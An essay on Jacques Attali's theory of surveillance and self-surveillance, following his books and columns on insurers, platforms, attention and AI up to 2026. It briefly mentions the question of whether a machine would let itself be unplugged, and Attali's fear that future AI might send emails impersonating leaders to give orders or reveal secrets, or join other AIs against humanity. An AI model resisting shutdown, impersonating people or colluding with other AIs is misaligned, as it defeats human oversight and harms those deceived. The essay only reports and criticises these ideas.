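# Jacques Attali on surveillance, self-surveillance and AI as a threat to democracy

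## The theory of self-surveillance in Attali's books, 1977 to 2006

Jacques Attali, a French economist and essayist, has argued since the late 1970s that machines for recording and measuring people will change how power works. In his account, companies and public bodies use connected devices to watch people almost everywhere, which he calls hypersurveillance. People then buy their own devices to watch themselves, comparing their weight, blood pressure or knowledge with norms that others have set. This is self-surveillance (*autosurveillance*). Attali thinks both endanger democracy because the power to set norms passes to unelected firms. The theory grew largely out of the economics of medicine, and his later columns extend it to artificial intelligence.

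Attali was born in Algiers in 1943. He trained at the École polytechnique and the École nationale d'administration, which supply much of France's senior civil service, and took a doctorate in economics in 1972. He worked with François Mitterrand from 1973 and became his special adviser when Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981. A decade later he became the first president of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which he had helped to found to support Eastern Europe after communism. He left in 1993 amid press criticism of how he ran it. He has since founded a microfinance charity and a consultancy, and chaired a commission on economic growth for President Nicolas Sarkozy. Between 1969 and 2023 he published 86 books. In many of the essays among them, he divides a very long history into stages and predicts the next stage from the pattern.

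### From the listening state to the health machine

Attali first came to surveillance through music. In *Bruits* (1977), known in English as *Noise*, he treats the control of sound as part of ruling. He lists eavesdropping, censorship, recording and surveillance among the weapons of power, and describes the modern state as both an enormous emitter of noise and a general listening device. In this account, the state does all the watching. He developed the idea that people might watch themselves most fully when he turned to medicine.

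*L'Ordre cannibale*, Attali's history of healing, appeared in the autumn of 1979. He explained its argument in Michel Salomon's book of interviews, *L'avenir de la vie* (1981). The interview needs some care, because partisan websites circulate extracts and translations of it that are sometimes distorted. An unofficial English version, *True interview with French socialist Jacques Attali* (2021), and a set of French excerpts with page numbers agree on the passage about "Big Brother". The remarks using the word *autosurveillance* come from the French excerpts.

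Attali starts from the rising cost of health care and education. Both consist largely of services that people perform for one another, and their productivity rises more slowly than that of factories, so they take up a growing share of a society's spending. (Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s using the performing arts as his example.) Attali expects an industrial remedy. He tells Salomon that prostheses copying or replacing functions of the body will take over from doctors, as washing machines did from washerwomen. The "cannibal" in the book's title refers to people consuming these manufactured copies of the body.

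Attali sees surveillance as part of every system of healing. In *True interview with French socialist Jacques Attali*, he says these systems all repeat the same operations: someone selects the signs to observe, watches them, denounces whatever disturbs them, negotiates with it and separates it off. Rulers treat social disorder in the same way. The operations stay the same, but the watcher changes. It was a priest in religious societies, a policeman when Europe locked up its sick and poor together, and a doctor in the nineteenth century. By 1979 Attali thought the doctor was losing this role, and he explained how.

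A health system under financial strain monitors its costs to survive. Because costs depend on how people live, it must also monitor behaviour, which requires standards of health and activity. Attali calls the result a "life profile", a way of living that keeps the system's costs down. Individuals then get tools to check themselves against the profile. The last step is prostheses, such as a pill coupled to a microcomputer that releases a substance into the body at regular intervals.

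Near the end of the interview, Attali makes the remark closest to his later theory. He tells Salomon that once self-surveillance products are on the market, people will adapt to meet the criteria of normality, and prevention will stop being coercive because they will want it. He had already rejected the comparison with Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where a visible centre watches people. He expected an "invisible and decentralised" Big Brother, and health machines that would enslave people for their own good. He also claims that a country could keep every formal rule of parliamentary democracy and still be totalitarian in daily life. That claim is about drugs that control behaviour, not measuring devices, though readers often conflate the two. The decentralisation is also incomplete, since a few pages later Attali expects medical files on magnetic tape to end up in one central computer,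 and asks whether the police will have access to it.

### The three waves

Twenty-five years later, in *Une brève histoire de l'avenir* (2006), Attali fitted self-surveillance into a history of the world. The chapter list of a later printing, Attali (2007), has one chapter for each of three "waves of the future": hyperempire, hyperconflict and hyperdemocracy. The book's editions differ. Attali updated it after the American banking crisis, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of the 2009 translation, *A Brief History of the Future*. The Romanian edition, Attali (2016), *Scurtă istorie a viitorului*, has copyright dates of 2006 and 2015.

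In the Romanian text, the sequence begins with the end of American dominance by 2035, after a financial crisis and a long struggle with global markets and large companies, especially insurers. Some ten regional powers then share the management of the world. Attali argues that this arrangement cannot last because markets cross the borders that confine democratic institutions. Around 2050 the market escapes democratic control and the hyperempire begins, a world market without a state above it, in which private firms take over even the army, the police and the courts. Hyperconflict is the war that may follow among states, religious groups, terrorists and pirates over oil, water, territory and belief. The book's summary gives it no separate date. Hyperdemocracy, a new worldwide balance between the market and democratic institutions, arrives around 2060 at the earliest. Ten years is very little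 time for a world empire to rise and collapse into war, but Attali partly answers this difficulty by saying that the waves will overlap and already do.

Attali explains the whole history by one process, in which entrepreneurs take a service that people perform for one another, sell it, and later replace it with a factory-made object. Cars replaced services in transport, washing machines in housework, and nomadic objects, his name for portable devices such as the mobile phone and the laptop, in communication. Repeating his 1979 cost argument on a larger scale, he expects the next major class of consumer goods to replace the services that remain, which are health, education, security and the other functions of the state. These goods are surveillance devices, and he expects them to take over from cars and nomadic objects as the main source of growth in the 2040s.

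### Why insurers set the norms

The state's decline begins when private clinics, universities and security firms start to compete with public ones, and governments have to treat foreign clinics as they treat public hospitals. Taxes fall, which helps mainly the rich, and people pay for services directly or through insurance premiums. Attali does not expect customers to pay less under the new system. Unlike public services, competing firms have to spend heavily to attract clients, which raises prices.

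Premiums thus replace taxes, and insurers take over the state's interest in how people live. An insurer pays when a client falls ill, crashes a car or loses a job, so it profits from every risk the client avoids. Attali expects insurers not only to collect premiums but also to check periodically that clients follow rules for reducing risk. In time those rules become worldwide norms for eating, driving, consuming and behaving. Smokers, drinkers and the obese pay a penalty, as do the careless, the clumsy and the absent-minded. Ignorance and vulnerability come to count as diseases. Companies face norms of their own, and because they pay part of their employees' contributions, they in turn require staff to look after their health, keep up their training and stay in shape.

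Attali argues that insurers will need hypersurveillance because they can stay profitable only if clients let a third party check that they comply with such norms. This monitoring will rely largely on nomadic objects. A phone already reveals where its owner is. Attali predicts that its successor, a single device joined to the body in some way, will act as both sensor and controller, and that companies will store its data and sell them to specialised firms and to public and private police. He also expects cameras and sensors to spread from public places to offices and homes, biometric checks to follow travellers, workers and consumers, and remote monitoring to gradually replace prison. He even sees a benefit, expecting less guilt and more tolerance where everyone knows everything about everyone. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast, in the same book, that anyone who hides their habits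 or state of health will be suspect from the start.

Attali expects self-surveillance to follow around 2050, when factories will produce devices that let people check their own conformity. His examples are bathroom scales, thermometers, breathalysers and pregnancy tests, which measure something, compare it with a value that counts as normal, and report the result to the user. Chips under the skin will do the same continuously for heartbeat, blood pressure and cholesterol. Software will do it for knowledge, and other devices for a household's savings or its use of energy and water. Each person will become their own doctor, teacher and inspector. Attali calls self-surveillance "the extreme form of freedom", limited only by the fear of failing to meet the norms.

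A hypothetical smoker born in 2000 illustrates how the parts of the theory connect. In 2035, public budgets and insurance schemes still spread the cost of illness across the population. During her forties, her taxes fall, her clinic goes private, and an insurance premium replaces the tax she no longer pays. The premium is higher because she smokes, and her employer, which pays part of it, wants her to stop. If she says she has stopped, the insurer wants proof, which the device she carries provides. At 50 she buys an implant, sees her blood pressure rising before the insurer does, and changes her diet that week. Nobody has ordered her to do this. She feels, with some reason, that she has taken charge of her health, but she is also doing the insurer's monitoring at her own expense.

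Attali describes no punishment for refusing self-surveillance beyond a higher price and suspicion, but these reinforce each other in a way he leaves implicit. Suppose three clients cost an insurer 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 euros a year, and each pays the average of 2,000. The healthiest can show her readings and get a policy at 1,000. The average cost of the other two is now 2,500, so the client who costs 2,000 saves money by showing his readings too. The last client pays 3,000 with or without the device, because the insurer can infer his cost from his silence. Economists call this unravelling, and it can happen without conspiracy or compulsion if the readings are accurate and the insurer is free to price by them.

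### Forecasts, arguments and the way out

That last condition shows why the decline of the state matters so much to the theory. A parliament can stop the process at its first step by forbidding insurers to set prices using health data. In the hyperempire no parliament is strong enough to do this, because contracts and arbitration replace laws and courts. But Attali writes that the insurers may be private or public. A public health fund also saves money when its members stop smoking, and could reward them for wearing a sensor. Self-surveillance could therefore arrive in a country with a strong state and no hyperempire.

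Attali's theory combines arguments with forecasts. He argues that whoever bears a risk has reason to watch the behaviour behind it, that watching requires a norm, and that people who expect an inspection will inspect themselves first. Readers can check these arguments now. The forecasts include every date in the theory, the retreat of the United States, the single device joined to the body, the rule of insurers over governments, and the dissolution of states into a world market. Most of the forecasts could fail without refuting the arguments. Attali supports the forecasts with the claim that history obeys laws and with analogies, chiefly to the succession of nine commercial capitals from Bruges to Los Angeles. That succession is weak evidence for when states will dissolve.

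He also protects the forecasts from refutation. He says he wrote the book so that the future would not resemble what he fears. He had told Salomon much the same about *L'Ordre cannibale*, saying that such a theory is useful only if the future it describes does not happen. If the hyperempire never comes, the prediction may have been wrong or the warning may have worked, and he gives no way in the books to tell which.

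Hyperdemocracy is Attali's reason for thinking the warning might work. In this future, altruistic and universalist movements, which he believes are already active, revolt against "the demands of surveillance", against narcissism and against the norms. World and continental institutions then limit the market and the modification of living things, and widen access to knowledge. What he calls a relational economy grows alongside the market, and its members provide services without seeking profit. Attali wants to put the new technologies to better use, so the devices can remain, but who decides what they are for must change. He says that hyperempire and hyperconflict seem devastating at first sight and that hyperdemocracy seems impossible, but he believes hyperdemocracy will win.

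The predicted revolt is the weakest part of the theory, and the problem comes from the strongest part, the account of self-surveillance. If self-surveillance works as Attali said in 1981, people want to conform and experience the norms as their own choice, so it is hard to see who would rebel. He answers in the book's opening summary that ecological, ethical, economic, cultural and political necessity will push the new movements to power, but this gives more reason to want a revolt than to expect one.

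Neither form of surveillance in Attali's theory depends on artificial intelligence. His chapter on the hyperempire includes personalised robots that help first the disabled and then everyone else, and a car that drives itself on motorways, but the surveillance relies on sensors, cameras, databases and chips. Comparing a pulse with a normal range requires only a table of values. He came closest to an exception in 1981, when he told Salomon that the treatment of mental illness would come to rely on electronic means, perhaps including a computer system for psychoanalytic dialogue. (Programs that imitated a therapist had existed since the 1960s.) He expected such means to define the normal precisely and to quantify social behaviour, and so to provide the criteria for conforming to norms. The passage of the 2006 book that most resembles later talk of superintelligence is about hyperdemocracy.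 In it Attali foresees a "universal intelligence", and Bates (2010), reviewing the 2009 translation on his blog, quotes him on a further "hyperintelligence" that would act in its own interests. Both grow out of pooled human minds, and the universal intelligence designs machines to serve it and to defend the common good.

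## How artificial intelligence entered the argument, 2007 to 2025

In Attali's 2006 theory, insurers set the norms and portable devices checked whether people met them. Over the next two decades he paid more attention to the companies that make the devices and hold the data, and eventually to artificial intelligence. He wrote about these subjects mostly in short newspaper columns, usually in response to events. He seldom referred back to the theory, so readers often have to connect AI with surveillance themselves.

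### From Apple to the data companies

Attali (2011) wrote *The World According to Steve Jobs*, a column for L'Express, when Jobs gave up running Apple in August 2011. He credited Jobs with understanding the process at the centre of the 2006 book, in which manufactured objects replace services and then create demand for new ones. He expected Apple to carry this process further with a television and probably with machines for education and health. Thirty years earlier he had feared that health machines would enslave people for their own good, but he gave no such warning in the column. He complained instead that Apple had built a closed world of services around its devices, which customers accepted because the devices were so attractive. The reform he asked for was a stable income for the young, so that they could afford the devices.

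Apple is a new kind of company in Attali's argument. Insurers have to reward clients for carrying a sensor or penalise them for refusing, whereas customers eagerly buy Apple's device, even though Apple also runs the services on it and sets the terms.

In 2017 Attali discussed AI in *La machine reste à des années-lumière du cerveau humain*, an interview with Campus, the University of Geneva's magazine. He limited the term to software that learns for itself, such as the programs that steer driverless cars or had beaten people at the board game go. According to the magazine's summary, he thought the risks were real but overestimated, provided someone could unplug the system at any time.

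Attali wants the plug because rules might not be enough. He would build in the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may not harm people and must obey them. But a machine might decide that serving humanity required destroying nature, and so condemn people indirectly. He does not consider whether such a machine would let anyone unplug it, a problem that AI researchers were already studying. When the interviewer asked who could impose rules on private, mostly American firms, he said hardly anyone could for now. He suggested an international charter with some form of international police to enforce it.

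Attali thought the risks of AI were overestimated, partly because injustice, inequality and climate change were more urgent, and partly because machines were so limited. He put AI's computing power at a few thousand neurons, compared with a billion in the brain (the usual estimate for the brain is about 86 billion). He told Campus that machines were light years behind in anything that needs constant anticipation. Driving is one such activity, and driverless taxis have since gone into service in several American and Chinese cities.

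In the 2017 interview, Attali expected AI to help with security, health, education and personal services, and so to reduce public spending and the need for taxes. In his 2006 account, the same services and the same fall in taxes had opened the way for the insurers. In 2017 he presented them as good news and did not mention surveillance. He described Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon as competitors that Europe could still catch if it set up a military research agency like the American DARPA.

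Attali is more worried about these companies in *Art the last bastion of freedom against artificial intelligence*, an undated column he posted on his website before his 2023 columns. He discusses the fear that a few firms, mainly Chinese and American, will "control all data and steal everything from us", and says the danger is real. He expects software to predict accidents and illnesses, which is useful, but also to advise people on what to buy and study, whom to love and perhaps how to vote. People will be free to ignore the advice at their own risk, but they will forfeit "all of society's protections". He does not explain why society would withdraw them. One possible reason is that the insurers he described in 2006 charge clients more for every risk they take.

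In this column, the norm has changed from a public standard to advice that a company computes from one person's data. Such advice is harder to contest than a blood pressure limit, which is roughly the same for everyone and which anyone can look up and dispute. Attali himself worries that software that knows everyone's taste could supply art to match it, until even the surprises were planned. He expects some people to smash the machines and others to prefer a human dictator to "a software". He hopes that artists and their audiences will turn the same techniques into instruments of freedom, but he proposes no law or institution to help them.

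### The pandemic and the economy of life

Covid-19 turned Attali's attention back to surveillance by the state. In *Preparing Ourselves for What's to Come*, an essay based partly on his 2020 book *L'économie de la vie*, Attali (2021) expects many leaders to keep emergency powers they had called temporary. He writes that if the epidemic kept returning, worn-out democracies would slide towards dictatorship faster as the demands of surveillance overrode the law.

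Later in the essay, which the Belgrade think tank CIRSD published in its journal, he explains why people would agree to this. Epidemics make people distrust one another, so they accept being watched in order to have others watched too, whereas an insurer's client gives up data for a lower premium. Attali thinks totalitarianism could advance in this way without a coup or a dictator, under politicians who still believed they were democrats. He mentions AI once, in a list of seven sectors that China planned to develop. He claims that all seven, including charging stations for electric cars, would strengthen the surveillance of citizens.

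Attali says other democracies should have copied South Korea, because it organised masks and tests early. He does not mention that South Korean officials also traced infections through phone locations and card payments. This suggests that a country can stay democratic while watching people closely in an emergency, which makes South Korea harder to reconcile with his argument than China.

Attali's remedy combines a "combative democracy" with a larger economy of life. The democracy would represent all social classes, protect life, admit what it does not know, tax great fortunes more heavily and weigh the interests of future generations. The economy of life would bring together all companies whose mission, directly or indirectly, is to let everyone live well. Attali puts its share of output at 58 percent in the United States, 56 percent in the European Union and 51 percent in Japan, and wants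 it to reach 80 percent. It includes health, education and clean energy, but also security, digital technology and insurance. In the 2006 book, Attali expected those last three industries to run hypersurveillance. Expanding them without changing who controls them could increase the monitoring he fears.

### ChatGPT and the hammer

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following March Attali asked its latest version what the world's main problems and advances would be in 2050. It replied that it could not predict the future, then listed climate change, epidemics and cybercrime among the problems. In *Chat GPT 25*, his Les Echos column of 31 March, Attali (2023) judged such programs not yet creative or truly useful. The title refers to a much later version. By then, he wrote, AI would be able to write novels and invent software that invents better software. It would also act on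 its own initiative, sending emails in a leader's style to give orders or reveal secrets, and several AIs might join forces against humanity. He called these dangers real and much closer than people believed. AI agents now routinely send messages and carry out long tasks for their users, though usually on instruction.

Attali again proposes a world charter along Asimov's lines, but adds that nobody will adopt it, because governments have failed to regulate taxation, nuclear weapons or genetic engineering effectively. The only way out he sees is "a planetary rule of law", as his English version puts it. He no longer mentions the off switch of 2017, and he offers little of the reassurance he gave then.

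In a calmer column, probably from the same year, Attali compares AI to a hammer, which people can use to build or to destroy. The column is undated, but its post number on his website places it after the one on ChatGPT. A 2023 date is also consistent with La Tribune (2023), which printed the hammer image and the contrast between an economy of life and an economy of death on 28 November.

In this column Attali treats AI as the latest method of predicting the future from past data, after those of farmers, augurs and meteorologists. He argues that power has always belonged to those who could predict or who employed people who could, as generals employed augurs and financiers employ analysts. AI quantifies what forecasters used to judge more or less by intuition, so it can forecast breakdowns, changes in demand, and the behaviour of customers, patients and students.

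This account of prediction links AI to Attali's older theory, although he does not say so. A company that wants to predict patients' behavior needs records of their past behavior. Once it has enough records, refusing to be watched protects people less. The insurer Attali described in 2006 needed a smoker's device to know whether she had quit. A predictive model could estimate this by comparing her shopping and movements with those of thousands of others, and the insurer could set her premium without asking her for proof.

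Attali thought this power had a permanent limit because AI learns from the past and would "remain incapable of predicting major disruptions". At a conference in June 2024, he described generative AI as promising for entertainment and translation but less dependable for critical tasks that need high accuracy, according to Artefact (2024), the company that organised the event. By the end of 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, often in a form that other software could check. Finding a new proof takes more than extending a trend, so prediction from past data is too narrow a description of what these systems do. This does not show that they can foresee a war or a financial crash. Attali derives his own forecasts from laws of history, so the limit he described applies to them too.

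Attali judges a use of AI by which economy it serves. Programs that help extract more oil or design more addictive drugs, foods and games serve the economy of death, while those that help cure, teach, manage scarce water or make democracy work serve the economy of life. His most frightening example is a laboratory where AI designs new molecules or organisms and robots make them without human intervention. The test is less useful there because the same laboratory could produce a medicine or a weapon.

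The test also misses the danger Attali had spent decades describing. An implant that tracks a diabetic's blood sugar and reports it to her insurer may well improve her treatment and so pass the test. Protection has to come from his other demand, for transparency at every stage and competent checks, so that the decision is not left to optimistic technologists, their employers or the financial markets. He does not say who would do the checking or what they could forbid. Artefact's summary of the 2024 speech still includes the test, but it lists training, fair pay and ethical practices instead of checks on companies.

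The hammer is a poor comparison for the same reason. Companies that run AI services can receive data from them and change how they work while people are using them, but a hammer's manufacturer can do neither after the sale. A hammer also can't send emails on its own initiative, as he had feared AI would.

### Music as an early sign

Attali thinks that music, unlike past data, can reveal the next disruption, an idea that goes back to *Bruits*. In another undated column, he argues that musicians explore what is possible faster than people in other trades because material things hold them back less. He says the concert hall came before the market economy took over, the symphony orchestra before the industrial age, and the gramophone before the consumer society. In his view, atonal music also foreshadowed the disasters of the twentieth century, and online music foreshadowed the virtual economy.

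Such pairs are easy to pick once both halves are known, and the one about atonal music is very loose. The case of recorded music is stronger, because songs make small digital files and the internet did disrupt record companies before most other industries. With AI, however, chatbots and image generators reached a mass public before song generators did, and Attali himself, in a column that appears to date from spring 2023, foresees "a musical ChatGPT". He did predict one development well in advance. In *Bruits* he argued that listeners would become composers, and AI tools now let people without training produce songs.

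In the same column, he suggests that researchers will find sounds that steer behaviour, perhaps towards buying a certain kind of product, and asks whether people should fear political or commercial manipulation through sound. He later argues that when anyone can compose, platforms will receive far more music than they can promote, so they will favour names the public already knows.

Attali brings these ideas together in a column listed on his website as "Music and AI: what does this mean for our societies?" The Taipei Times (2025) printed a version on 30 November 2025. Attali tells the history of music as a succession of paymasters, from the lords who commissioned works to the bourgeois who bought concert tickets and then the record companies that paid royalties. Algorithms come next, and he fears that musicians will become their employees or even their slaves. He cites a forecast by CISAC,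 the international confederation of authors' societies, that musicians could lose about 24 percent of their income by 2028. He also sees listeners becoming slaves to algorithms "that tell them what to listen to and how". He does not mention that a streaming service can do this well only if it records what they play.

The European AI Act requires transparency about sources, and engineers are working on watermarks that would trigger small automatic payments to artists. Spotify has promised three large record companies that it will seek artists' consent and pay them. Attali calls these protections largely illusory, because the payments will be too small and nobody will really control them. He thinks musicians should run their own businesses and rely on concerts, which he says no machine can replace, and that listeners should help shape what they hear. But in the version on his website, he admits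 that artists will need the platforms for distribution and visibility for some time, which leaves them dependent on the companies they are supposed to escape. He ends that version by saying that AI could either abolish freedom or multiply it. In the Taipei Times version, he asks schools to develop creativity and says that AI seems well on its way to reducing freedom.

### What had changed since 2006

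By 2025 Attali worried less about insurers than about the companies that hold the data and run the algorithms and, since the pandemic, about governments that rule by fear. The means of surveillance had also changed since his early model of self-surveillance, bathroom scales, which show the reading to the person standing on them. A recommendation system shows people only its conclusion, and the company keeps the readings. People still supply the data through their choices, but they no longer do the measuring, so "self-surveillance" fits this arrangement less well.

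Attali's 2006 book relied on a distant revolt, but his later texts proposed remedies that people could start on now, such as an off switch, checks on companies and lessons in creativity. He still wanted global laws, thought that surveillance devices could also serve good ends, and expected most people to accept surveillance willingly.

Attali had not yet combined his arguments about surveillance and AI. He did not mention surveillance in the hammer column, his fullest account of what AI does, and he barely mentioned AI in the 2021 essay, his fullest account of surveillance from these years.

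## Attention, company rule and the future of democracy in the columns of 2026

In January 2026 Attali finally put surveillance and prediction into the same argument. He wrote that by mid-century some societies would combine a prosperous market with digital monitoring and predictive analytics that curb their citizens' freedom. The forecast comes from a column on authoritarian rule, in which he still expects democracy to win. Two other columns from early 2026 give reasons to doubt that it will. He argues in one that platforms and AI are wearing down people's ability to think, and in the other that the masters of Silicon Valley want to take over from governments.

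### How capturing attention becomes power

The column on attention, which Attali posted on his website in spring 2026, starts from the biological fact that the brain can concentrate on only a tiny part of the information around it. Attali distinguishes three states of attention. In what he calls mental idleness, people ignore the signals around them and are bored, meditate, reflect or create. In deliberate attention, they choose what to concentrate on, which lets them read and learn. In reflex attention, a shock, a threat, a novelty or an emotion draws them in involuntarily.

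Attali thinks reflex attention is displacing deliberate attention because letting something catch one's attention is easier than holding or redirecting it. In his account, the amygdala, a part of the brain that reacts to threats, favours alarming content, while the dopamine-based reward system encourages compulsive checking. Critical judgment needs the prefrontal cortex, which he says works only during deliberate attention or idleness. Psychologists distinguish voluntary from involuntary attention, but his anatomy is too simple, since the prefrontal cortex also takes part in quick everyday decisions. His political argument depends only on the claim that alarming material is hard to ignore.

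He says rulers have always exploited this, with rhetoric, rites and spectacle, and later with the press, radio and television. He also thinks that idle minds threaten a ruler more than anything else, and that rulers therefore try to keep people from being bored. He gives no example of a ruler who feared the people's boredom or of a revolt that grew out of it.

Social networks turned the old practice into an industry. Their engineers want users to spend more time in front of the screen and to buy things, so they favour whatever triggers reflex attention. Generative AI makes it much faster to tailor the material. A copywriter who spent half an hour on each of 10,000 versions of an advertisement, each for a different kind of reader, would need 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A language model can write them in an afternoon. Attali expects manipulation to become faster, finer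 and harder to detect, though only experiments can measure how much the tailoring adds.

The campaign must also know which reader should get which version. Attali writes of messages that fit each person's psychological profile, but he does not explain where the profile comes from. A company would have to build it from records of what people read, watch and buy, so his argument depends on the hypersurveillance described in his 2006 book. That book imagined patients who study their readings and correct their conduct, whereas in 2026 he fears spectators "gorged on reflex information", whom another video is enough to keep in line without a norm or insurance premium.

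In Attali's worst case, everyone loses the capacity for idleness and deliberate attention, and power passes to those best at capturing attention and preventing thought, whom he identifies as private American companies and Chinese dictators. He calls the result a "totalitarianism of attention" and thinks only individuals and nations that strengthen their ability to think will escape it. He warns that schools, universities and businesses have very little time left to give everyone a critical mind.

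This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. An advertising-funded platform makes money when users stay, whichever candidate they support, and rival parties can all buy its advertisements. Attali admits that the relationship between American platforms and political power is still unclear. "Totalitarianism" suits China better, because one party controls the platforms there. It fits the United States only in the looser sense Attali used in 1981, when he applied the word to daily life under a working parliament.

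### A milder version in English

Social Europe's *Taking the Battle for Human Attention Seriously* (2026) is another version of the column, dated 30 March. It came through Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion pieces to newspapers, and IPS Journal published the same text. Attali begins with a US civil suit in which, he writes, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately addicting young users and harming their mental health. He calls the verdict "probably just an early skirmish" in a long war.

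The verdict supports part of his argument. If designers can addict teenagers, they can capture users' attention against their interests. But a finding about young people's health does not establish whether the same designs endanger elections. The verdict also slightly weakens the case for the website version's pessimism, because a jury in the companies' own country held them responsible.

The English text omits mental idleness and contrasts only fast, reflexive attention with slow, deliberate attention. It also omits the claim that rulers fear idle minds, the "totalitarianism of attention" and the Chinese dictators. Attali instead compares private platforms in the United States, a state-controlled system in China and regulation in Europe. He credits the point about thousands of engineers exploiting human weaknesses to Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, whom he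 doesn't name when he makes the same point on his website.

He also develops the idea of "agenda shifting", which he only touches on in the website version. Political actors stop trying to win an argument and instead change the subject, flooding the public with new controversies until an inconvenient truth disappears. This strengthens his case because it means the danger does not depend entirely on AI being persuasive. Easily produced controversies can bury a scandal even if they change nobody's opinion.

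The versions also differ in how they quote Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who described attention as scarce in 1971. In Social Europe, Attali quotes him as saying that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", which is part of a sentence in Simon's essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. On the website, Attali quotes him as saying that each person has too little attention for all the information demanding it. That reads like a loose paraphrase, perhaps translated into French and back, and should not be in quotation marks.

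Simon, writing about management, wanted organisations to build systems that take in more information than they pass on, so that people have less to read. Attali concludes from the same scarcity of attention that a market for it will form and its price will rise.

In Social Europe, he sketches three futures. In the bleakest, personalised information bubbles become total and people no longer share a reality. In the middle case, regulation steadies the system but leaves its incentives unchanged. In the most hopeful, where he comes closer to Simon's advice, institutions redesign how they handle information and use AI to protect attention. An assistant that filtered a hundred messages down to three would protect attention, but it would need a great deal of information about its user, and the company running it would decide what the user never saw.

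On his website Attali puts his trust in education instead. In a talk summarised in HEC Paris' *Jacques Attali : The 3 Major Threats of The Next 50 Years*, he warns that screen addiction threatens young people's attention span and likewise calls for continuous, personalised education, though personalising it also requires data about each pupil.

### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Attention is a means of power, but those who hold power usually also want to justify it. Attali considers how Silicon Valley might do this in a column about Peter Thiel, a German-born American investor who had come to Paris to lecture on the Antichrist at the Institut de France. Attali calls him one of the founders of PayPal, Facebook and Palantir, but Thiel was Facebook's first outside investor, not a founder, as Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* for Fortune.

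According to Attali, Thiel believes that democracy is incompatible with freedom and capitalism. This fairly reflects a 2009 essay in which Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. His religious argument is more recent. In the summer of 2026, after Attali's column, Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay in the Catholic-leaning journal First Things, in which Thiel says the Antichrist interests him "mostly because nobody else is talking about it".

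Lichtenberg explains that Thiel and Wolfe imagine the Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who speaks of safety and ethics and uses the dangers of climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify sweeping powers. They take the figure partly from the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose fictional Antichrist declares, "Christ brought the sword. I shall bring peace." In their view, climate activists and AI safety researchers unknowingly help him, because they ask for the treaties, regulations and moratoriums that a future world ruler would need.

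Attali's summary is harsher than Lichtenberg's. He writes that Thiel sees any attempt at global governance as a manifestation of the Antichrist, whereas Lichtenberg describes campaigners whom Thiel considers naive and institutions that someone else might later misuse. Attali also accuses Thiel of caricaturing the Christian idea of the Antichrist, which he defines as an imitation of good that promises order, peace and security while destroying freedom. The administrator described by Thiel and Wolfe closely fits that definition.

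Attali argues that the investor talks like this because Silicon Valley's leaders cannot say what justifies their power. They control AI, biotechnology and neuroscience, have almost unlimited money, and hold a growing share of what used to be national sovereignty. "Progress" no longer persuades many people, because it creates injustice and destroys nature. So, in his account, these leaders borrow from religion and speak of inventions as miracles. Since they find it hard to describe the paradise they are offering, they rely on an enemy. They cast the state as the Antichrist, which turns a dispute over regulation into a struggle for civilisation.

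In the hyperempire of the 2006 book, companies took over public functions because they could supply them on the market, and customers did not ask what entitled the companies to rule. The new column adds an ideology for company rule, but nearly all the evidence comes from Thiel. Attali moves from him to "the masters of Silicon Valley" without showing that others share his theology, and most technology executives defend their companies in more ordinary terms.

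Lichtenberg gives Attali some support, noting that Thiel opposed regulation on political and economic grounds for decades before he called it spiritually dangerous. He also says the theory closes off debate, because nobody can discuss the details of AI regulation in good faith with people they regard as helpers of the Antichrist. But he thinks Thiel may well be sincere. Attali's description of the religion as a veneer is a claim about Thiel's motive, and Thiel could sincerely hold a belief that also suits his interests.

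Attali concedes that the arguments of Thiel and his peers "are not without merit", because democracy and the market are only makeshift institutions and cannot supply a human ideal. He warns that without higher values, the "tyrannical individualism of the digitally powerful" will sweep both away. He then looks for an ideal for Europe and rejects republicanism (some countries are monarchies), continental patriotism, Judeo-Christian civilisation and the protection of heritage. He settles on social rights, human rights and fundamental freedoms, and adds a taste for risk, a refusal of fear and the search for sovereignty. He describes the result, in religious language of his own, as an imperfect paradise on earth.

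Attali does not mention that Thiel's warning closely applies to him, though he has called for global rules on AI for years, and once for an international police to enforce them. He also does not notice how similar their fears are. In 1981 he feared machines that would enslave people for their own good, and Thiel fears an administrator who would do much the same. Both men expect people to welcome their ruler. Thiel thinks regulators will prepare the way for such a ruler, while Attali is more afraid of companies. Thiel's own company, Palantir, sells surveillance and data analysis to governments.

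### Why Attali expects democracy to return

Attali (2026) shows much more faith in the market in *The Authoritarian Illusion*, another Project Syndicate column, which the Taipei Times printed on 25 January. He recalls that people declared democracy dying in the 1930s, when fascist governments looked efficient, and again when Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and then China grew rich under state capitalism. He says the same impression has returned because voters constantly compare their slow governments with leaders who act fast.

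He calls the impression an illusion because authoritarian governments carry out plans well but are bad at noticing mistakes. Officials who fear punishment distort information, and leaders who never face voters become arrogant and then blind. Inequality can look smaller under a dictatorship only because nobody is allowed to report it.

This explains why dictatorships make errors, but a government can make errors for a long time without falling. Attali therefore adds that markets produce individuals who weigh their options, choose and often change their minds, and he thinks they carry these habits into politics. He concludes that no government can control "a free consumer accustomed to choosing" forever.

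The four Asian economies he mentions give this claim mixed support. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies as they grew richer. Singapore has a thriving consumer market, but one party has governed it since before independence. Hong Kong's residents had decades of practice as consumers but still lost much of their political freedom after 2020.

Attali expects more setbacks over the next five years, followed by the hybrid regimes with their digital monitoring. (The Taipei Times changed his "will" to "would" here, which makes a plain forecast look conditional.) But he says that nobody can govern an educated, connected, mobile, ageing and complex society through fear for long. Such a society may submit for a time or "consent out of exhaustion", but eventually it demands choice and responsibility. He sets no date for this, so a hybrid regime could last for generations without proving him wrong.

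### Can the distracted consumer save democracy?

In January, Attali expects markets to train people to choose as free consumers, which takes deliberate attention. In his March column on attention, he says that people are losing this attention, and he blames companies that compete in a market and profit by stopping people from thinking.

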